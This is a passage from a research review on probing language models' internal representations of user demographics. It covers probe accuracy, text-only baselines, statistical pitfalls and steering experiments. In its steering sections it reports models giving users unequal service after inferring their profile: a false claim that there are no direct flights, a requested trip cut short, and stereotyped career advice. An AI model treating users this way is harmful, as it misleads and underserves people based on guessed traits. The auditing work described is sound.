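Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether a probe trained on stated identities also responds to indirect cues. They used Magistral, Qwen3, GPT-OSS 20B and the much smaller OLMo2-1B. In 2,500 invented messages, a user stated a gender (male or female), a race (Black or White) and a class (rich or poor). They added 500 ordinary questions that disclosed nothing about the user, and translated a quarter of all the messages into ten other languages.

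Each identity message also mentioned someone with different attributes. In one, a woman said she was White and poor and that her neighbour was rich. Without such mentions, a probe could learn to detect the word "rich" anywhere in the conversation. The researchers later tried harder cases, such as a pregnant user describing how a poor Black man gave her his seat at a bus stop, and reported that the probes still performed well.

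On held-out messages with stated identities, the probes' AUC averaged at least 0.99 over the three attributes for the larger models and 0.921 for OLMo2. Since the answer was in the text, this is close to a check that the method works, and testing whether the probes transfer to names is more informative. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took 50 common first names for each gender and 50 common surnames each for Black and White Americans, and wrote 25 messages per name in which the user gave the name and stated no other identity. In Magistral, AUC was 0.989 for gender from first names and 0.984 for race from surnames. The other models showed the same pattern.

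This seems to conflict with Tonneau and colleagues' finding that models seldom identified Black users from a name when asked. Part of the explanation may be that AUC measures only the order of the scores. If surnames shifted the race score slightly but consistently, the AUC could be near-perfect even when "Black" was not the model's most likely answer. The two studies also used different models and kinds of names.

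For occupations, the researchers wrote messages in which users mentioned one of 50 jobs, and compared each job's average probe score with US labour statistics. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that the jobs fall in the same order by probe score as in the statistics.

| Model | AUC on stated identities | Gender score and share of women in the job | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
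| Magistral 24B | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |

The gender scores follow the workforce closely. The class scores follow it less closely, and in two of the models wages explain little of their order. Preferences also affected the scores. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes with an earlier survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, by gender, race and class. For pairs of items that respondents clearly distinguished, GPT-OSS's scores matched the survey's order about 80% of the time on gender and race and 68% on class, compared with 50% by chance.

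These results show that messages from a user who mentions nursing produce activations resembling those from a user who says she is a woman. They don't prove that the model has inferred this user's gender. Older word embeddings already placed "nurse" near "she", and the probe may be detecting that association. The probe's training on third parties makes this explanation less likely, but the name and occupation messages were all in the first person, so they can't rule it out. An auditor could test it directly by checking whether "my brother is a nurse" shifts the score just as much.

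Names do not always leave such a clear trace. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, in which users signed their prompts with a male or female name. The best probe identified the name's gender 71.7% of the time, and probes at most layers were right 61% to 68% of the time, against a chance level of about 50%. The messages were about something else, and the probes used activations averaged over all tokens, which may dilute the effect of one name.

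### Stereotyped interests and contradictory identities

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández separated stated identities from stereotypes by building every user message from templates. They covered 13 groups across age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They added race and a non-binary gender group to Chen and colleagues' categories, and left out education and the middle level of socioeconomic status. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

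The researchers trained their probes only on introductions. Some included an identity, and those that didn't, such as "Hello, can I ask you some questions?", were labeled "no information". Without this label, a probe that has to choose between male and female would assign a gender to every user. They used the same added prompt as Chen and colleagues. In cross-validation, accuracy reached 100% before the second half of the layers in every model.

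The researchers then applied the probes to conversations with an introduction and six further rounds, in which the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. They searched 141 social science articles and an existing bias test for stereotyped items and collected 404, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. Some conversations used these items, and others used neutral ones, such as bread or watching films.

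When users stated an identity and then discussed neutral subjects, the probe could usually still recover the identity at the end of the conversation. Accuracy stayed above 90% for all attributes in Llama, but fell to 67% for age in OLMo. This could mean that OLMo's activations retain less information about the user as the conversation continues, or that a probe trained on introductions works less well later in a conversation.

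Stereotyped topics had a large effect on the probes' predictions for users who stated no identity. For Gemma, the probe predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of neutral conversations and in 98.8% of those about stereotypically Asian items. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When users asked direct questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. Answers to indirect questions did show an effect for some groups and models. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian items, for example, Llama was asked for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

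The most demanding test had users state one identity and then discuss interests associated with another, such as a man who asks about clothing design. A stated identity usually reduced the effect of the stereotypes, but it didn't always prevail:

- In Gemma, the stereotype prevailed for users who said they were non-binary or White, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. The probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of these conversations and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%.
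- In Llama and OLMo, the main effect was on gender. The probe assigned Llama's users a gender other than the stated one in up to 38.6% of conversations.

A user who corrects the model at the start may therefore still end up with the wrong profile, at least as measured by the probe. These conversations are an extreme case, though, because all six rounds fit the same stereotype, whereas real users also ask questions unrelated to it.

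Some of the probes' readings are also doubtful. In neutral conversations, where the correct answer was "no information", the age probes for Llama and Gemma tended towards "child" as the conversation went on, although nothing in a conversation about bread and water suggests a child. Predictions for Gemma's other attributes became more random. The probes were trained on single introductions, and seven messages of small talk may produce activations unlike anything in their training data. An auditor should run this kind of neutral conversation before relying on a probe, to see how often it predicts an attribute without evidence.

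### Probes on real conversations

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on conversations with real people who had reported their own demographics. They used PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries, and 26,521 English conversations from the Community Alignment Dataset, with 1,220 people in India and the United States. They trained probes on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations at the last token.

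The probes beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common answer, but only in some of the later layers. The exception was Gemma's probe for education in PRISM, which did not beat these baselines at any layer. The scores were low. With all groups included, macro F1 peaked at around 0.4, and for Gemma on the Community Alignment Dataset it stayed around 0.3.

The researchers also trained probes to distinguish between two groups of equal size, often groups that were far apart. In PRISM, for example, they compared people aged 18 to 24 to people aged 55 or over, and people with no more than secondary schooling to people with graduate or professional degrees. The best of these probes reached a macro F1 of around 0.7, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict, which makes sense because it affects how people write.

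To test whether a more capable model might do better, the researchers used Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. They gave it the full text of PRISM conversations and prompted it to pick one option for each attribute. It returned answers for 7,481 of the conversations. The table shows micro-averaged F1 in percent, which equals the share of correct answers when each conversation gets one answer per attribute.

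| Attribute | Always the most common group | Random guess | Kimi K2.6 | Kimi's lead over the most common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 58.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 | +11.5 |
| Gender | 49.8 | 33.3 | 58.6 | +8.8 |
| Marital status | 59.3 | 25.0 | 58.3 | −1.0 |
| Religion | 59.9 | 25.0 | 58.8 | −1.1 |
| Age | 52.8 | 33.3 | 50.5 | −2.3 |
| Ethnicity | 73.2 | 25.0 | 68.4 | −4.8 |
| Education | 59.7 | 33.3 | 33.0 | −26.7 |

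Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes for which Kimi did better than always guessing the most common answer. It tended to choose large groups, such as male, White or aged 18 to 34, and it never guessed that a user was 55 or older. It did no better than chance on education, often choosing the middle level although most PRISM participants are highly educated. The researchers tested what Kimi wrote and did not probe its activations, but the results suggest that the text of these conversations often reveals little about who the user is.

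### Why synthetic and real conversations disagree

The main reason is probably that real conversations contain less evidence about the user. In the 2025 study, a stereotyped conversation contained six cues in a row to the same group. One real user in PRISM asked how to earn extra money to pay off credit card debt and then how to stop overspending, which gave some evidence about the user's finances but almost none about age, gender or race. In the Community Alignment Dataset, about three-quarters of the conversations opened with a question written by the researchers who built it, so the user's first message carried no information about the user. Real conversations are also short. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) gives an average of 3.4 turns for PRISM.

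Role-played conversations are written to display an attribute. *How High Is 0.6?* found that a classifier given only the words of Chen and colleagues' conversations was about as accurate as their probes.

The position of the probe is a less likely explanation. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues took activations at the end of the conversation without adding a prompt, which could have lowered their probes' scores. But Chen and colleagues' control probes also had no added prompt and were still more than 90% accurate.

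The scoring also makes the gap look larger than it is, because an AUC of 0.98 for two groups and a macro F1 of 0.4 for several groups of unequal size are on different scales. The balanced comparisons account for this, but their score of 0.7 is still far below what the synthetic studies report.

Finally, a probe trained on self-reported demographics tests whether the activations reveal the user's actual demographics. An auditor may care more about the demographics the model infers, which can be wrong. Suppose a model treats everyone who asks about clothing design as a woman. A man who asks about it would receive whatever treatment the model gives women, but a probe that read "woman" from the activations would be scored as wrong because he reported being a man.

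Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to measure what the model itself infers about the user. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user and used its preferred answers as labels. The 13 attributes included gender, education and trust in AI. They first trained probes on 15,000 artificial messages, each with an explicit cue followed by an ordinary task. In all three models they tested, these probes reached a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, but only 0.39 to 0.43 against the model's answers on natural conversations.

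Probes trained on the activations from natural conversations did much better, at 0.70 to 0.72. This suggests that activations in ordinary conversations contain information about the models' guesses about users, and that a probe trained on explicit cues largely misses it. However, a multiple-choice question forces the model to pick an answer, so the label may record a guess that the model would never have made unprompted. The score also doesn't measure how many of the guesses were right. More than half of the "natural" conversations, about 31,000, were prompts from a collection of attempts to get around safety rules, so they aren't a typical sample of users.

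The low scores on real conversations are good evidence that a single short chat seldom reveals a user's demographics to a model of this size. They are weaker evidence about chatbots that store a user's name or remember past conversations, because those systems can accumulate cues. An auditor of such a system should train and test the probe on conversations that include the stored information, and decide beforehand whether to label the user's true attributes or the model's guesses.

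### Attributes with little evidence

The evidence is broadest for gender, because all of these studies included it and the probes responded to stated identities, names, occupations and hobbies, but this evidence covers men and women. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández found no stereotyped items for non-binary users, so they could only test how well a stated non-binary identity persisted. PRISM has 21 non-binary participants, which is too few to fill this gap.

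Most of the strong results on race concern Black and White Americans. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probe has only those two categories, so it would place an Asian user somewhere between them. The 2025 templates add Asian and Hispanic users, but signal their identity through stereotyped items. The balanced comparison in real conversations was also between White and Black users, and *PRISM-X* counts only 122 Black participants in the original dataset.

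The evidence for education comes mainly from Chen and colleagues' role-played users, and education is the attribute for which the probe failed on real users. The evidence for socioeconomic status comes entirely from synthetic text, since neither collection of real conversations records income or class. PRISM records religion and marital status, but it has few Muslim or widowed participants. None of the probes described here covers disability.

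The findings also come from a limited set of models. The largest one these researchers probed for demographics has 24 billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial chatbot.

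## Checking that a probe shows more than the wording of the conversation

A model computes its activations from the text, so a probe can detect a user's attribute only if something in the conversation reveals it. Sometimes that clue is obvious. If a user writes "as a mother of two", for example, a program that searches for the word "mother" will identify her as a woman without a language model. If a probe does no better than this search, its success doesn't show that the model inferred anything about her.

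Role-played conversations are full of clues to the user's demographic group. For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated conversations by telling the role-playing model the user's gender and adding, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." As a quality check, they then had GPT-4 guess the gender from the finished text, and its guess matched the assigned label in 93% of conversations. This confirmed that the labels fitted the conversations, but it also means that the label can nearly always be guessed from the text alone.

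Chen and colleagues' reading probes would probably have become more accurate from the early layers to the later ones even if they had only picked up the raw text. The probes took activations at the last token of an added prompt that was the same in every conversation about a given attribute. Before the first layer, the activations at that token are identical for all users, and they differ only after the layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues suggested that the general rise in accuracy meant their probes did more than pick up the text, but the rise shows only that this information arrived. The model could have inferred something about the user or only passed on the user's words.

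### The text-only baseline and the recovered share

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes comparing a probe's score with a text-only baseline and a ceiling. The baseline is the accuracy a simple classifier reaches from the words of the input alone, and the ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows.

To find the baseline for the role-played conversations, Garg counted the single words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters in each conversation, giving less weight to items that occur in many conversations. Garg then fitted several classifiers to these counts, chose the best one using part of the training data, and tested it once on the 20% of conversations that had been set aside. Anyone with the conversations and labels can repeat this without access to the chat model.

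The recovered share is the part of the gap between baseline and ceiling that the probe closes:

recovered share = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

A share of 0 means that the probe did no better than the word counts, and a share of 1 means that it reached the ceiling. A negative share means that the word counts did better. For gender, the reading probe's accuracy was 0.94, the baseline was 0.92, and Garg set the ceiling to 1:

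(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Garg's own figure is 0.27, because it uses unrounded accuracies. Neither figure is precise, because the 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from 0.89 to 0.94. The share would be 0.45 at the lower end of that interval and zero at the upper end.

The ceiling is uncertain too, because nobody knows how accurately an ideal reader could identify these users. If the true ceiling is below 1, the calculation understates a positive share. But a better text classifier might raise the baseline, which would lower the share. Garg therefore treats the shares for published probes as approximate.

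### Garg's results for four user attributes

The table compares the baseline with the reading probes, which used the added prompt, and the control probes, which did not.

| Attribute | Text-only baseline (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | Recovered share, reading | Recovered share, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 | −0.09 |
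| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe scored within the baseline's confidence interval, and every control probe scored below the baseline. The recovered shares look more extreme than the accuracies because the gaps between baseline and ceiling are so small. For education, the gap is only three points, so a control probe four points below the baseline gets a share of −1.17. When the gap is this small, comparing the accuracies directly, as Garg does, is better.

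The clues were in the users' own messages. Without the assistant's replies, the word counts were still right 91% to 98% of the time.

The baseline word classifier was less accurate when the training and test conversations came from different models. Garg trained it on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. Its accuracy was 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. There is no figure for education because the released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations about it. Garg concludes that the classifier had partly learned the style of the model that wrote the conversations.

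Another likely explanation for gender is that Llama-2-Chat's conversations reveal it less clearly, since a classifier trained and tested only on those conversations reached just 0.77. The equivalent scores were 0.93 for age and 0.97 for socioeconomic status, so training on the other model's conversations lowered those scores by five and seven points.

A lower baseline makes a probe's score more informative. If a gender probe trained on GPT-3.5's conversations still scored 0.94 on Llama-2-Chat's, where the baseline is 0.76, its recovered share would be (0.94 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.75. Garg's reanalysis does not include this figure because it uses the published accuracies, which combine both sources.

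Garg says the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user profile in Llama-2-Chat, because the conversations were written to reveal the users' attributes. A probe could score well whether the model had inferred those attributes or merely preserved the user's vocabulary.

Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the predictions for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. These people had not been told to display an attribute, which makes the test more realistic. But at least 17 of them were in the "adult" category, all 19 had a degree, and 11 were women, so always answering "adult", "college" and "female" would have been right at least 82% of the time (47 of 57 cases). Averaged over all turns, the predictions were less accurate for women (58.6%) than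 for men (70.4%), but the sample is too small to give the difference much weight.

### Perfect scores on templated pairs

Many audits train probes on template sentences about third parties rather than on conversations with users. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) wrote 340 pairs of sentences for each of gender, race, religion and age. The two sentences in a pair described the same job, trait or activity and differed only in a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman". They trained probes on four sizes of GPT-2, on BERT, and on Qwen2.5-7B, the only recent model of the six.

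The probes' AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. This is expected, because the probes used activations averaged over every token, including the attribute's marker, such as the word "woman". A text search for that word would also score perfectly. Because the baseline and the ceiling are both 1, the formula for the recovered share divides by zero, and the test can't show that the model adds anything to the wording.

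A perfect AUC also hides how far apart the two groups are. Hai and Li measure this with the separation, s, which is the distance between the groups' average activations divided by the spread within each group. If the averages are 8 units apart and the standard deviation is 2, s is 4. Real activations contain many numbers, so the calculation also has to allow for correlations between them. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the highest possible AUC is

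AUC = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A separation of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, 2 gives 0.92 and 4 gives 0.998. Above that, there is almost no room for the AUC to rise. In the experiment, the separation ranged from 8.3 for gender in Qwen to 39.8 for age in the largest GPT-2, but both probes had the same perfect score.

To test more natural text, Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the sentences and kept the 208 pairs in which both markers remained. The AUC stayed at 0.98 or above in all three models they compared, but the separation fell to 40% to 57% of its value on the templates in the two GPT-2 models, and to 24% to 38% in Qwen. An auditor who reported only the AUC would have missed almost all of this change.

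The separation can be misleading when each text's activations contain more numbers than there are texts. In simulated data with 768 numbers per text, 300 texts and no real difference between the groups, the usual formula gave a separation of 3.24, while Hai and Li's method gave 0.50. Their method splits the data in two, estimates the difference in each half and combines the estimates, so that chance differences tend to cancel out.

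### Low scores on texts with few clues

A low score can be just as misleading, because a probe can't detect an attribute that the text doesn't reveal. Hai and Li mixed their marked sentences with unmarked ones about a "person" or an "individual", which they labeled at random. When 30% of the sentences had a marker, the AUC dropped to between 0.67 and 0.73, although the models were the same.

When the probe compares one text from each group in this mixture, the chance that neither has a marker is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and in those comparisons it does no better than chance. In the other 51%, a probe that separates the markers well will rank the two texts correctly. The highest possible AUC is therefore 0.51 + 0.49 / 2 = 0.755. A score of 0.72 is close to the best that any classifier could achieve on these texts, although it would be mediocre if an AUC of 1 were possible.

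Garg found a similar effect with small models trained to combine the results of several scientific studies. A probe for a statistic that the models needed explained 64% of its variance on familiar data and 40% on noisier data. In this artificial task, Garg could calculate the ceiling and baseline exactly. The ceiling had fallen from 82% to 47% and the baseline had risen from 1% to 9%, so the probe recovered 78% of the gap between them on familiar data and 82% on noisier data. Without these calculations, the drop from 64% to 40% would suggest that the models represented the statistic less well on noisier data.

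A low ceiling may also explain the low probe scores on real conversations in PRISM.

The AUC needed for significance also depends on the number of test texts. If a classifier has learned nothing, its AUC on 150 texts from each group varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so a score has to exceed about 0.555 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 50 texts from each group, the threshold is about 0.595.

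Cross-validation makes these scores more variable, because the probes for different parts share much of their training data. Hai and Li found that it increased the standard deviation by 17% to 31%. To be safe, they multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which raises the two thresholds to about 0.58 and 0.63. They also found that repeating the cross-validation five times on the same texts and treating the results as independent produced false alarms in 22% to 37% of tests instead of 5%.

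### Testing on unseen cues

A more demanding test uses different cues for training and testing, so that memorised words no longer help. Garg applied this test to probes that predict whether a statement is true. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier using only word counts was right at least 97% of the time, so a high probe score on those statements is weak evidence that the probe detects more than wording. When Garg trained the word-count classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, its accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. Published probes trained and tested in the same way reached 97%, a recovered share of 0.94. Number comparisons contain no clues to Spanish vocabulary, so these probes must have relied on something the models had computed.

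The closest equivalent for user attributes is Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's experiment, in which probes trained on stated identities ordered unfamiliar names almost perfectly by gender and race. A word classifier trained on the same messages would have had very little information for ordering those names.

Hai and Li ran a similar test with occupations. They applied the gender probes trained on sentences with gender markers to sentences without them, about people in 16 jobs, nine held mostly by men and seven mostly by women. The AUC for telling the two kinds of job apart ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models. Each job had appeared equally often with male and female markers in training, so the probes could not have learned the stereotype from their labels, and it must already have been in the models' activations.

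They also trained new probes directly on the sentences about these jobs, and those probes had an AUC of 1.000 in every model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probes may have memorised the job titles. The cross-validation kept each combination of job and sentence frame in either the training or the test part, but it seems to have allowed the same job to appear in both parts in different frames.

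*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that beat the text-only baseline on a related question. The study used 903 generated prompts asking for help with decisions in 15 high-stakes domains. Each prompt mentioned a demographic detail, and the probes classified whether it was incidental administrative information or subtly relevant to the decision. The test prompts came from a different generator than the training prompts.

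The probes' AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for word counts and 0.71 to 0.72 for sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text. The recovered share, meaning how much of the gap between the word-count baseline and a perfect score of 1 the probes closed, is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.61. With only the embeddings as a baseline, the share would have been about 0.75, so researchers should use the strongest text-only baseline available. The result concerns how a prompt presents a demographic detail, not whether the model has inferred someone's group. Language models wrote the prompts, and people might distinguish incidental from relevant details differently.

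### Control tasks and combined classifiers

A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. A control task keeps the texts and activations but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones that follow a fixed rule. In a study of names, the researcher could toss a coin for each name and use the result to label every message from users with that name. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them in new messages only by memorising which name received which label.

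If a probe scored 0.95 on gender and 0.90 on the coin-toss labels, most of its accuracy on gender could come from memorising names. If it scored only 0.55 on the coin-toss labels, memorisation would be a poor explanation. Flexible probes can memorise more than linear ones, which is one reason researchers usually prefer linear probes.

Tossing the coin separately for each text leaves the probe no rule to learn, so a score above chance on held-out texts suggests an error in the procedure. Hai and Li ran 72 tests of this kind on their unmarked sentences, and none produced a significant score.

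An audit that uses a control task still needs the text-only baseline, because a probe might fail on the arbitrary labels, as it should, and still predict gender accurately only because of phrases such as "as a mother of two".

Comparing a probe's score with the baseline can fail to reveal information that is in the activations but not in the word counts. For example, a probe and a word classifier could each be right about 92% of users but wrong about different ones. A researcher can check for this with conditional probing, which means training another classifier on the word counts and activations together and seeing whether it does better than one trained on the word counts alone.

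Garg ran the combined test, which adds a model's activations to a baseline, on a model trained to play the board game Othello, where a move can flip discs already on the board. The baseline included who had placed each disc but ignored the flips. Adding the activations changed a linear classifier's accuracy by −0.001 when the labels were black, white or empty, but improved it by 0.18 when the labels were whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe can therefore miss information when the researcher's labels don't match how the model represents it. Garg did not report a combined test for the user attributes.

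### A checklist for published probe results

- Find out who wrote the texts. If a language model had instructions to display the attribute, expect high scores from the wording alone.
- Look for a text-only baseline from the same texts, labels and split. If its confidence interval includes the probe's score, the probe has not shown that it adds anything.
- Check the gap between the baseline and the ceiling before interpreting a recovered share. If it is only a few points, compare the accuracies instead.
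- See whether the test used new cues, or at least texts from a different source. High scores on template pairs say little about either the model or the size of the difference.
- Ask how the probe did on arbitrary labels, especially if it isn't linear.
- If the score is low, check how many texts revealed the attribute at all and whether the sample was large enough to detect it.

A probe that passes these checks is good evidence that the activations contain more information about the attribute than word counts can recover. It does not show that the model uses the attribute when it writes an answer or makes a decision.

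## Testing whether the inferred user profile changes the answers

Researchers can test whether the inferred user profile affects the model's advice by altering the profile inside the model while leaving the conversation unchanged. They can also change the cues in the conversation and compare the resulting changes in the activations with those in the answers.

### Steering the profile

In their 2024 study of Llama-2-Chat-13B, Chen and colleagues altered the profile directly. They used the weights of their control probes as directions, so that adding the direction for "female" should make the model treat the user as a woman. They added each direction at a strength of 8 to the activations at the last token in layers 20 to 29, repeating this until the answer was complete. They had chosen the layers and the strength by trying a few other questions.

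For each of their four attributes, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, for example once steered towards "female" and once towards "male". GPT-4 then judged which answer fitted which group. It was right for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

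Steering by the same distance with the reading probes succeeded less often, in 80% to 93% of cases, although those probes had predicted the attributes slightly better. The best direction for reading an attribute is therefore not always the best one for changing the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes did better because they were trained on activations from just before the model responded, across many different requests.

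These success rates show that the model can produce recognisably different answers for different profiles. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the questions were chosen to be sensitive to the attribute and the steering may have pushed the activations further than a real conversation would. They also don't measure whether either user got worse advice.

### Tailored answers and worse answers

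An example from the same study shows why the content of the answers matters. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues steered the profile towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Whether a direct flight exists depends on the departure airport, not on the traveller's income, so the second answer is unequal service. A usefully tailored answer would have listed both direct and connecting flights, with the cheapest first. That would have helped a user with little money, and a wealthy user wrongly profiled as poor would still have learned about every option. An auditor should therefore check whether both users got the same facts, the same options and equally thorough help, since a difference in wording or emphasis may be harmless.

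The 19 volunteers who tried the chatbot found similar problems when they used a dashboard to change their profiles. One asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives and got eight days after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Three others got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. These are anecdotes from a small group, but it is hard to defend shortening the trip a user requested as personalisation.

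The man who wanted the Maldives itinerary also kept getting suggestions for dresses. He would have welcomed suggestions for men's clothes, so his complaint was that the profile was wrong, not that the model used one.

### Restoring the identity the user stated

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández tested whether steering could correct a wrong profile. In their synthetic conversations, some users stated one identity and then discussed interests stereotypical of another group. These interests affected both Gemma's activations and its answers. When users asked for advice or a story that called for knowledge of their background, the share of answers mentioning the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points.

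The researchers then steered each model towards the identity the user had stated, using directions from probes trained on introductions such as "I am a 16-year-old". To check the result, they again added a prompt such as "I think the gender of this user is" and compared the probabilities of its possible endings. By the end of the conversation, the stated group was the most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. The researchers had to choose the steering strength carefully, because at high values the answer was only the name of the group.

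Steering was less useful for users who had not stated an identity. The researchers tried to make the profile neutral by steering towards the "no information" label. For some attributes, this made the models less likely to complete the added prompt with the stereotyped group, but they generally mentioned that group even more often when giving advice or writing stories. This may be because the probes had learned "no information" from short greetings, so that the direction represents a greeting without an identity more than a neutral view of the user. An auditor who had checked only the probabilities would have judged the correction a partial success.

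### Career advice from a remembered sport

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also steered their models, but only on questions that asked the models to guess something about the user, such as whether the user's first name was Luna or Max. The guesses shifted steadily as the steering grew stronger. This confirms that the directions affect what the models write about a user's identity, but a model could guess a user's gender when asked and still ignore it when giving advice.

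To test the chatbot's advice, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had users ask which of two jobs would suit them better, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. They used 200 pairs of jobs, asking about each pair five times. Some users stated their gender in the question. For others, the chatbot's instructions mentioned a sport the user played, as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation. They chose the sports by the gender their probes predicted from each one.

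When a request stated a gender, GPT-5 refused more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. When it had only the sport, it did answer, and it recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport. The figure for female-associated sports is 62.5%, but the paper is inconsistent about what it measures. In the text, it is the share of male jobs, which would make the effect of the sport about 20 percentage points. In the graph's caption, it is the share of stereotypical recommendations. If that means female jobs for these users, the effect is about 45 points. On either reading, the remembered sport changed the advice, and an audit that used only stated genders would have recorded almost only refusals.

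First names also affected the answers. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often when its memory contained a female-sounding name as when it contained a male-sounding one. It suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male-sounding names.

The evidence that the inferred profile affected the advice is indirect. GPT-5's weights are not public, so the researchers could not probe it, and they did not steer any model while it gave career advice. GPT-5 may have inferred the user's gender from the sport, or it may have associated boxing with certain jobs without inferring anything about the user.

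### Matching the activations to the recommendations

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured models' activations and film recommendations in the same conversations. GPT-4o wrote cued and neutral versions of 50 scenarios in which a user sent five messages and then asked for five films. In the cued version, each message contained one demographic cue, such as a reference to Kwanzaa or to playground games. The neutral version replaced the cues with ordinary details, and the assistant's replies kept to the same topics. Neither version named the user's group. The cues covered nine groups by race, gender and age. The models tested were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4.

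The researchers measured the change in the recommendations in two ways. They compared the films' plot summaries to detect any change of theme, and they had GPT-4o count the films associated with the cued group. One of the researchers independently labelled 90 of the films and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% for race and 83% for gender, but only 63% for age.

Depending on the model, the cues significantly changed the recommendations for four to seven of the nine groups. Cues for Black users and for children had an effect in all five models, and cues for White users had none in any of them.

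To find the layers responsible, Yan and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the neutral conversation, but at one layer they replaced the activations at the last token with those from the cued conversation. They then checked how far this moved the probabilities for the first token of the answer towards those of the cued conversation:

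score = 1 − (distance from patched to cued) / (distance from neutral to cued)

If the neutral and cued probabilities are 0.20 apart and patching one layer reduces the distance to 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.75. That layer's activations are therefore enough to produce most of the difference. The actual formula adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the score stable. Yan and colleagues scored every layer this way, then kept the ten layers with the highest average score for each model and group.

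At those ten layers, they measured the length of the difference between the cued and neutral activations and divided it by the length of the activations for the film request alone. This gave one number per pair of conversations, which they compared with the change in the films.

| Cues | Correlation with change in plots | Correlation with change in group-associated films |
|---|---|---|
| Black users, five models | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
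| Children, five models | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| Asian users, Llama only | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Adults, Llama only | 0.17 | 0.29 |

At the highest correlation, 0.87, the size of the internal difference accounts for about 76% of the variation in how much the plots changed. The correlations were generally weaker where the cues had little effect on the recommendations, and for White users none exceeded 0.34.

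The pattern also appeared when Llama recommended books or articles, but not for every group. With cues for women, the correlation with group-associated items was 0.66 for films, 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles.

These correlations show that the internal difference and the change in recommendations grow together, but not that the difference represents the user's group. A conversation that mentions anime will produce different activations from one that doesn't, and the model may recommend anime films simply because the user seems to like them. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate this explanation from an inference about the user's group.

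### Two cues at once

Real users reveal more than one attribute, so the researchers also wrote conversations with two cues for one attribute and two for another. For comparison, they replaced one attribute's cues with neutral details and kept the other's. They then tried to reconstruct the internal difference for the mixed conversation from the two single ones:

mixed difference ≈ a × (difference for race) + b × (difference for gender)

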